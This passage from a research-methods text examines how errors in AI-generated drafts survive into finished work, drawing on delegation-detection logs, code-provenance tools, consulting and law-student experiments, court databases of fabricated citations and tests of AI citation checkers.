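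Most of this success came from the simulated sessions. The classifier's accuracy on the real writing sessions, calculated from the published figures, was roughly 90%, but labelling them all "collaboration" would have been right 87% of the time. In programming, the equivalent figures were about 65% and 60%. Timing alone therefore did little to distinguish people who worked with AI from people who barely used it.

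Delegation was easy to detect partly because the researchers defined it by its timing. Each simulated writer pasted 90% to 98% of the document in one to three blocks, then changed 3% to 12% of the characters at a real writer's pace. The researchers acknowledge that the separation is "partly by construction" and that the result does not show how common delegation is. When they split the pasted text into smaller chunks, the classifier still caught 82.5% of cases. However, it would miss someone who retyped an AI answer at normal speed.

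The method is poorly suited to studying how people review a draft. The night-bus analyst might paste in the AI summary, spend an hour checking all 20 claims against the evaluation and correct the two false ones. Her session would consist of one large insertion, long pauses and a few small edits, much like the simulated delegation. An analyst who pasted in the summary, answered her email and changed two adjectives would produce a similar record.

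False flags also add up when delegation is rare. Davalos and Zhang tested a simpler rule that flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters. It caught 97% of simulated delegation and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real sessions. If one session in 50 were delegated, the rule would flag about 19 of the 20 delegated sessions in every 1,000, along with about 17 of the others, so nearly half of the flags would be false. The full classifier made far fewer mistakes, but it was tested only against simulated cheating, and Davalos and Zhang argue that a flag should never do more than start a conversation with the student.

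### What survives in prose and in code

In the same study, writers kept 92.8% of the AI characters they had accepted, while programmers kept only 13.7% of accepted autocomplete suggestions intact and discarded 62.2%. Davalos and Zhang suggest that code gets more scrutiny because people can run it and see it fail, whereas reading a false sentence produces no visible failure. This is plausible, and it would make summaries riskier than programs.

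The two percentages are not comparable, though, as the researchers caution. The prose figure counts characters, while the code figure is based on matching runs of 20 characters between the suggestion and the final program. A 40-character suggestion, the shortest they counted, contains 21 runs of that length, and changing one character in the middle can break 20 of them. A programmer who renamed a variable could therefore seem to have rewritten the line. The prose also consisted of stories and essays built from short suggestions the writers had chosen, so keeping them does not necessarily mean the writers failed to check anything.

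*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of 53,600 developer edits, measures retention in a way closer to how researchers measure edited drafts. It counts the deletions and replacements needed to turn the AI's code into the final version and treats the rest as retained. It also records where in the code each edit falls. Like the measures for prose, these measures don't show whether an edit fixed a mistake.

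### Matching AI replies to later edits

Several systems from 2026 connect what a chatbot wrote to what the person did next. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, built an extension for a popular code editor that saves the conversation with the AI and keeps a hidden history of every change to the code. Software then compares the AI's proposed code with the changes made in the next five minutes. It allows for small differences and labels each change as a full match, a partial match or no match. It flags unmatched changes as possibly copied from elsewhere if they are very large or would require typing faster than 100 words a minute.

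The researchers tested the extension with 41 students during a two-week project and collected 2,034 prompts and 8,239 code edits. Only 29 students produced chat records, because others had used tools such as ChatGPT in a browser. The AI's share of edits fell slightly as the project went on (a correlation of −0.22 with the session number). The students may have become more independent, or they may have moved to tools that the extension couldn't record.

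One student spent 11 minutes pasting the same error message into the chat, and each time the AI changed the code in a way that led back to the original error. The log contains many edits and questions, but the failing program, rather than the student, exposed the mistake each time. A log can look like careful checking when the person is only passing messages between two pieces of software.

*Editrail* (2026) traces AI-written, pasted and human-edited code in a similar way. Across 40 programming sessions of 20 minutes, 15% of edits came from autocomplete and 7% were people's changes to AI code. The AI's share ranged from 4% to 99% between participants, but participants received one of two sets of instructions about using AI, which probably explains some of the range.

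These systems automatically determine where the code came from. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, instead classified how students used a chatbot's replies. They divided chats and code edits from 79 students learning a web programming tool into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. They labelled each segment passive, active or constructive, once for how the student asked for help and once for how the student used the answer. In 44% of segments, the student was passive in both.

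Their definition of passive use includes copying an answer, retyping it, and reading it before moving on to something else. A student who reads an explanation, checks that it is right and continues would therefore get the same label as one who accepts it without thinking, unless she also edits something or asks a further question.

The labels are also hard to assign. After four rounds of discussion, the raters agreed on 71.6% of labels for how students used answers. In a test on 150 segments, the best language model matched the human labels on 63%, although it did better at recognising passive use, with an F1 of 0.76. Labelling errors will weaken the correlation between any indicator based on such labels and other measures.

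*Offloading Score* (2026) comes closer to testing a behavioural measure against an outcome. It compares a score for how much people relied on AI with how well they could later answer questions about the system they had worked on. The correlation was −0.145, stronger than the −0.101 of the best rival measure, but the score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in understanding, and some participants with high scores still understood the system well. Understanding is also a different outcome from catching errors, and none of these systems checked whether the user had corrected known mistakes.

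### What an indicator would need

A log-based indicator would have to link reviewers' behaviour to particular claims. Suppose researchers keep the source in a separate window and record which passages each reviewer opens. In the earlier worked example, 40 reviewers corrected 72 of 160 planted errors. Suppose the log divides the errors as follows.

| Reviewer opened the relevant passage | Planted errors | Corrected | Correction rate |
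|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| No | 100 | 24 | 24% |

Opening the passage would then be a useful but imperfect sign that the reviewer caught the error, since 12 errors remained after reviewers had looked at the source. The researchers would need to find a similar gap with new reviewers, new documents and other types of error. They would also need to show that the passages opened predict corrections better than simpler measures, such as time spent or the share of the draft kept.

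Using the result at work takes another step. Reviewers tend to look up claims that seem suspicious, so they open passages more often for false claims than for true ones. A live log shows the rate for all claims, nearly all of them true. If reviewers in the experiment opened the passage for 37.5% of false claims and 25% of true ones, the rate for false claims was 1.5 times as high. An office where reviewers opened 10% of passages might then expect a figure of 15% for false claims, and an estimated correction rate of:

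(15% × 80%) + (85% × 24%) = 32%

This assumes that the 1.5 and the two correction rates are the same at work as in the experiment, where errors were more common and reviewers may have been more alert. For an omission, the nearest equivalent in the night-bus example would be whether the analyst reached the page about the grant.

Opening the source could also stop being a useful indicator once staff know that managers treat it as proof of care, because they can open it without reading it. Planting errors in a small sample of test documents every few months would show whether people who open the source still catch more of them than people who don't.

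## How model errors reach finished work in consulting and law

A client or judge sees only the final version of a document. The propagation rate is the share of errors in the AI text that remain in that version, and it was one in three for the night-bus briefing. If researchers plant the errors and measure only the text the reviewer hands in, the propagation rate equals the retained-error rate. The two differ when other people work on the document afterwards. Researchers can also calculate a propagation rate for the model's own mistakes, as long as someone has found them all.

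### Following an error into the final text

Researchers first save the AI text exactly as the person received it. They check it against the source, list every false claim and missing fact, and see which of these errors remain in the finished document. They also check the finished document against the source, because the person may have added new errors.

An error can change form before it reaches the finished work. If the AI text wrongly says that passenger numbers rose by 14% and the analyst writes that growth was "in double digits", the error has survived, but a search for "14%" won't find it. She might also use the 14% to work out how many extra buses the city needs, and that number will be wrong too. The propagation rate counts only the original error from the AI text, so researchers should report the knock-on mistakes separately.

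When several people handle a document, researchers can calculate the share of errors that gets past each of them. If 60% of the errors get past the analyst and half of those get past her manager, 30% reach the council. The manager's rate applies only to errors the analyst left in, which are probably harder to spot than the average error. A manager who misses half of those might have caught most of the errors in the original draft if she had reviewed it first.

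The propagation rate is harder to measure when people chat with a model instead of starting from a draft. Someone may ask ten questions and use two of the answers. If researchers count errors in the eight unused answers, the rate will look low even if the person never checked anything.

### Errors that people make without AI

People also make mistakes when they work alone, so researchers need to know how many errors the finished work would have contained without the model. Suppose 50 analysts each write a night-bus briefing from a separate AI draft that contains two errors, and 50 others write one without AI. The researchers pair each unaided briefing with one of the drafts and check whether it contains the same errors, as it might if the model and the analyst both misread a confusing table. They then count all the other errors.

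| Errors in 50 finished briefings | With an AI draft | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an error in the paired draft | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Any other error | 30 | 80 | −50 |
| Total | 70 | 90 | −20 |

Of the model's 100 errors, 40 reached the council, a propagation rate of 40%. Unaided analysts made ten of the same 40 mistakes, so the drafts added only about 30. The analysts with drafts also made 30 new errors of their own, compared with 80 for the unaided analysts, so the drafts seem to have prevented about 50. Overall, the briefings written from drafts had 20 fewer errors.

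A researcher would need to report both the 40% and the totals. The 40% alone would make the drafts look harmful, but the totals don't show that more than half of the remaining errors came from the model and that better checking could have removed them.

The 50 prevented errors are a net figure. The drafts may have prevented 60 errors and caused ten, perhaps because some analysts skimmed the evaluation once they had a summary of it. The totals also count all errors equally. If the inherited errors included the missing grant deadline, and most of the prevented ones were misspelt street names, the council would have been better off with the unaided briefings. Researchers can check this with a second table of only the serious errors.

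### The 2023 consulting experiment

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants on realistic consulting tasks, with or without GPT-4. They sorted the tasks by whether each lay inside or outside the "jagged frontier", their term for the uneven boundary between what the model could and could not do well. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, summarises the results.

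| | Tasks inside the frontier | Task outside the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 23% to 28% faster with AI | 18% to 30% faster with AI |
| Rated quality | 40% higher on average | higher |
| Correct recommendations | not reported in the review | 19 percentage points lower |

On the task outside the frontier, consultants made a recommendation that the researchers scored as correct or incorrect. Consultants with GPT-4 were correct less often than those without it, but raters judged their recommendations to be of higher quality. A manager could therefore receive a well-argued case for the wrong decision and find nothing in the writing to make her doubt it.

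The comparison with unaided consultants shows how much harm the model did overall, but not the propagation rate. A fall of 19 points means that for every 100 consultants, at least 19 who would have been right alone gave the wrong answer with GPT-4. Suppose the model gave everyone the same wrong recommendation, and every consultant who was wrong handed it in. The propagation rate would then equal the share of consultants who were wrong with the model, which would be 34% if 15% of unaided consultants were wrong and 49% if 30% were. The finished answers also don't show whether a consultant copied the model's mistake or made the same mistake independently.

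Dell'Acqua and colleagues also measured "retainment", the amount of ChatGPT's text that a consultant kept in the final answer. On the task outside the frontier, consultants who kept more of the text tended to perform worse. Consultants who worked with the model in either of two more active ways did better than those who used it passively. Both findings are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the 19-point fall, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model but the consultants decided how to use it. Those who found the problem hardest may have both kept more text and done worse. Also, when the model's answer is wrong, anyone who keeps more of it will tend to be wrong, just as people who pasted more text in the trip-planning experiment kept more planted errors.

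The experiment is now old, and a task that GPT-4 failed at may be easy for a 2026 model. The 19-point difference also comes from a task that the researchers picked because the model would fail at it. Consultants at work don't know in advance which tasks a model will fail at, and the experiment can't show how often such tasks come up.

### Hallucinations in law students' work

Researchers in law ran similar experiments as the models improved. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) describes the earliest, in which students took law exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and its effect depended heavily on the student's starting ability. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) then gave law students four realistic drafting assignments. GPT-4 made them faster but changed the quality of their work little or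 not at all.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that counted invented material in the work students handed in. It compared two newer tools: o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves cases and statutes and bases its answers on them. The 127 students, from Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI, in random combinations.

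Each condition would have 254 assignments if every student finished. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the hallucination counts for the two tools, and vLex, which owns Vincent, quotes the count for unaided work.

| | Hallucinations found | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

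Students working without AI produced four hallucinations, while the o1-preview work contained 11, so the model seems to have added about seven. Without the unaided group, all 11 would seem to come from the model.

Even that is uncertain. The o1-preview group and the unaided group had 15 hallucinations between them, split 11 to 4. If o1-preview had made no difference, each hallucination would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if one student had produced several of the 11. Hallucinations are rare, so even a trial with 762 assignments is too small to compare them precisely.

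vLex announced in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its product, Vincent, hallucinated even less than the students did. Students using Vincent produced three hallucinations and unaided students produced four. Those counts are compatible with Vincent users producing anything from about a ninth as many hallucinations as unaided students to more than four times as many. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude more cautiously in their abstract that Vincent avoids introducing more hallucinations, but seven cases can't rule out a sizeable increase either. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the trial.

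These counts are not propagation rates, because they include only the errors left in the submitted work. The 11 invented facts or cases left in the o1-preview work would mean that students caught almost half if the model had shown them 20, but nearly all if it had shown them 200. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to several research tools and checked the answers by hand. Westlaw's AI research tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The study did not test Vincent, so its results can't be combined with the student counts to calculate a propagation rate.

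As in the consulting experiment, writing quality was a poor guide to accuracy. Graders rated the work better on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, mainly for clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence that the tools made the work more accurate was mixed, except for o1-preview on an assignment about a single complaint, which the students had in front of them. A single short source gives the model and the student less to get wrong and is easier to check.

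### Summaries chosen for their quality

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, ran the legal experiment closest to the night-bus example. In it, 206 law students read three complaints and answered questions about them. The full complaint was always on the screen. Some students also saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the summary, some saw both and some saw neither.

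Highlighting cut the time students took by about 30% without lowering the quality of their answers. Summaries did not change time or quality, and students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone. The questions were about details that a one-sentence summary would rarely contain, such as the state in which a company had an address, so the students had little reason to rely on the summaries.

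The experiment could not show whether errors propagate, because the researchers removed the bad summaries first. Two attorneys rated the AI's summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers used only the 58 that both considered ready for publication. They excluded the other 42, including nine that neither attorney approved, and left the effect of AI mistakes to future work. A follow-up could use those nine as natural errors, but someone would first have to establish what was wrong with them, since a summary can be unfit for publication because it is clumsy rather than false.

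The researchers did test for a subtler influence. They asked students whether the plaintiff should win, reasoning that an AI summary has no legal bearing on that question. If students with summaries had answered differently from those without, the summary would have distorted their judgement. A question like this would be useful in any propagation study, because a draft can change a reader's overall view without passing on a false claim. For example, the night-bus summary might make the pilot look like a success through its selection of facts, even if every claim in it is true.

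### What AI-assisted revision did to strong memos

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz gave about 100 second- and third-year law students a legal problem about restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. They followed the students' work through several stages. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an article by a consultant who commented on a draft of the trial paper, describes the four tasks.

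| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the law from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | no AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | no AI | no AI |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's case | 60 minutes | no AI | no AI |
| Revise that second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The students who had started with AI wrote better first memos, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and better second memos after they lost access to it. The researchers had expected them to do worse without AI because they would not have absorbed the sources. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage in the second memo disappears when the researchers control for the quality of the first.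 He concludes that AI helped the students understand the law.

Another explanation is that the students had their first memo beside them while they wrote the second. Neither group used a chatbot at that stage, but the AI group was working from a document the chatbot had helped to write. Copying from a better memo would produce the same statistical pattern as better understanding, and it would also carry over mistakes. If Gemini had misstated an exception to the rule and the student had not noticed, the error could have shaped her whole analysis of the client's case, even though she wrote every word herself. To trace such errors, researchers would have to keep the first AI answer and compare it with the final memo two stages later.

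The researchers probably reduced the errors in students' work by telling them to read the sources, check Gemini's synthesis against them and ask follow-up questions. This was feasible because the packet was 12 pages long. Students given the same synthesis with no instructions, or with 200 pages of sources, might have checked less.

The time limit also affects the comparison with unaided work. In the comments under Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one reader argued that students without AI had too little time to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that 75 minutes had proved adequate in testing and that the control group used an average of 69.46 minutes. An average so close to the limit suggests that many students were still working when time ran out, and the researcher accepted that some would have done better with longer. He added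 that lawyers often work to tight deadlines. The limit is reasonable for predicting what happens in a busy firm, but it favours the AI in a test of whether AI leads to fewer mistakes than careful unaided work.

In the final task, everyone had 20 minutes to improve their second memo with Gemini. Weak memos tended to get better, and strong memos tended to get worse. The article by Midwest Frontier AI quotes the paper as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases.

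Here the person wrote the draft and the model edited it, so the errors to trace are in the model's edits. Schwarcz speculates that Gemini subtly altered wording in ways that made the memos less precise and more repetitive, and that students, tired at the end of a three-hour experiment, accepted the changes. People rereading their own writing already know what they meant, so they may not notice when an edit changes the meaning. For example, they could miss a change from "the court may enforce the restriction" to "the court will enforce the restriction", which reads more smoothly but is wrong.

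Part of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. A high grade usually reflects some luck as well as a good memo. Suppose the average grade is 70 and two graders' marks for the same memo have a correlation of 0.7. Memos that one grader marked at 85 would get an average of about 80.5 from the other, even if nobody had changed a word:

70 + 0.7 × (85 − 70) = 80.5

Memos with low first marks would rise in the same way. This effect, regression to the mean, produces the pattern the trial found, in which weak memos improve and strong ones get worse. A control group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change came from grading, tiredness or the 20-minute limit, but all the students revised with Gemini. Comparing each pair of memos line by line would be a more direct test because it would show whether the model's edits had introduced errors.

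### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and language models sometimes invent cases or attach the wrong name to a real one. Courts have caught many of these errors. Damien Charlotin, a data scientist and lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented content. Joanna Goodman reports in the *Law Gazette* that it held 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the United Kingdom. Most involved fabricated case law.

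In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Their list includes data from Charlotin's list, so the two figures can't be added together.

An invented case in a recent brief almost certainly came from a language model, because lawyers rarely invented cases before these models existed, although Liu and colleagues found an example from 2009. Most other errors are harder to trace, since a lawyer can misread a judgment as easily as a model can.

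In a recent British case, a judge in the Insolvency and Companies Court queried a citation from the law firm Pinsent Masons. The junior associate who had submitted it replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers responsible for the case did not know that the associate had used AI. The judge had access to the associate's chat transcript, which Goodman calls unusual, and it showed that the tool had repeatedly reminded the associate to check citations against authoritative sources. The firm apologised and referred itself to the regulator. The transcript makes it possible to trace the error from the model through the associate and past the supervisors to the judge. A propagation study would need a similar record for every document.

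### Why the counts give no rate

To calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain a fabricated citation, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI and what share of the faulty ones were exposed. Nobody knows the first number. The table shows how much the estimated rate depends on both numbers, treating each of the 1,598 cases as one filing.

| AI-assisted filings | Share of faulty filings exposed | Faulty filings | Faulty share of AI-assisted filings |
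|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | all | 1,598 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | one in ten | 15,980 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | all | 1,598 | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | one in ten | 15,980 | 1.6% |

The assumptions are arbitrary, and they give answers that differ by a factor of 100. Even the right answer would not be a propagation rate, because calculating that rate requires the number of fabricated citations in the drafts, including those that lawyers found and removed before filing.

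Liu and colleagues measured how often models produce such citations. They gave 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, asking for legal documents like the ones in which courts had found fabrications. The answers contained more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in two legal databases. About 25% of citations were fabricated in the earlier GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers counted only citations to non-existent cases and mismatched names, so these rates exclude real cases cited for something they don't support.

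At the GPT-5.1 rate, a document with 20 citations would contain 1.3 fabricated ones on average. Newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so lawyers have more to check and each check takes longer. If many people file documents drafted this way, either they are removing most of the fabrications or courts are missing them, and we can't tell which from the court counts.

The number of recorded cases has grown steadily, possibly because more people are using AI, judges and opposing lawyers are looking harder for fabrications, or the compilers are finding more of the decisions. People who represent themselves account for a growing share of the cases every year, according to Liu and colleagues. Many of them have no access to commercial legal databases, and some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of how carefully lawyers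 check drafts than the headlines suggest.

Courts are also better at exposing some errors than others. In litigation, the other side has a reason to look up every citation, and a nonexistent case is easy to identify once someone looks. Alex Smith of iManage, a legal software company, told Goodman that mistakes in contracts may go undiscovered until a dispute arises. David Howorth of Avvoka, which makes software for drafting contracts, is more worried about a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. A contract can be in force for years with such a clause in it. A lack of recorded errors in AI-assisted contracts would therefore not be evidence that the contracts were sound.

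### AI citation checkers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could find false citations before a filing reaches a judge. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided and confirmed only 42 of these as correct. Across these 1,300 items, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

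The researchers planted five kinds of error: non-existent cases, mismatched names, wrong page references, misquotations and misstated rulings. When they replaced a citation with an invented one, they changed it throughout the brief, so a checker couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions. They tested the systems on 390 of the items. Some systems could search legal databases and the web, while others answered from the text alone.

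| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, was right about three-quarters of the time and missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer who relied on Opus 4.8 to check a brief would miss those errors, and one who relied on GPT-5 would waste time checking sound citations.

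A larger share of the flags would be wrong in real briefs, because far fewer than a quarter of their citations are false. If the test items had the same mix as the whole collection, and each flag concerned one citation, Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged about 6.4% of the sound citations. Of 1,000 citations written by GPT-5.1, about 66 would be fabricated. At the same rate, Opus 4.8 would wrongly flag about 60 of the other 934, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 66 fabrications.

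Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database the systems searched. The test items included 132 correct citations that were missing from the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because GPT-5 more often looked for the case elsewhere. Some apparent false alarms were real errors. The checkers found more than ten citation typos by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, which would count as false alarms unless the researchers corrected their list. Lawyers were therefore already making milder citation errors before they had AI.

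Every system except the smallest found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page references were the hardest to find. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, compared with 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings. Liu and colleagues conclude that misstated rulings were the hardest type for all the systems, but these figures don't support that. They also describe misstated rulings as the type most likely to affect the outcome of a case, which is a better reason to worry about the roughly 17% that GPT-5 missed.

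The researchers tested the checkers without lawyers, so the results don't show how much a checker would lower the propagation rate. A lawyer who gets 60 false alarms may stop looking at the flags, and one who gets no flags may stop checking for errors.

### Practising lawyers and planted errors

None of the legal experiments described here gave practising lawyers an AI draft with planted errors. The participants in the controlled trials were students. Nielsen and colleagues describe two studies of working professionals, but neither could measure whether AI errors reached finished work. Chien and Kim had practising attorneys use language models and asked them how productive they had been. Norkute and colleagues timed two legally trained employees as they reviewed AI summaries of complaints for a legal publisher, and found that one kind of highlighting cut the average time from 148 to 83 seconds.

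Norkute and colleagues could not say whether the faster reviews were as careful, because the employees had to hand in acceptable work and the researchers had no numerical measure of quality. Planting a known error in some summaries would have provided one. If the employees caught as many errors in 83 seconds as in 148, the highlighting would have saved time without making the reviews less careful. If they caught fewer, some of the time saved would have come from checking less.

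Such a test is hard to run on live work because outside researchers cannot see confidential client documents. Old court briefs are public, so researchers could give lawyers excerpts like the Princeton ones, half with planted errors, along with a subscription to a legal database and a task such as turning the excerpt into a section of a new brief. Some lawyers could have an AI checker and others not, and a further group could write the section from the cases alone. This experiment would measure the propagation rate, the effect of the checker and the errors that lawyers make without AI. However, people wrote these briefs, so the excerpts differ from a model's draft in style and probably in the mistakes they contain. To study AI drafts, researchers could have a model write the excerpts, then check every citation by hand before planting the errors.
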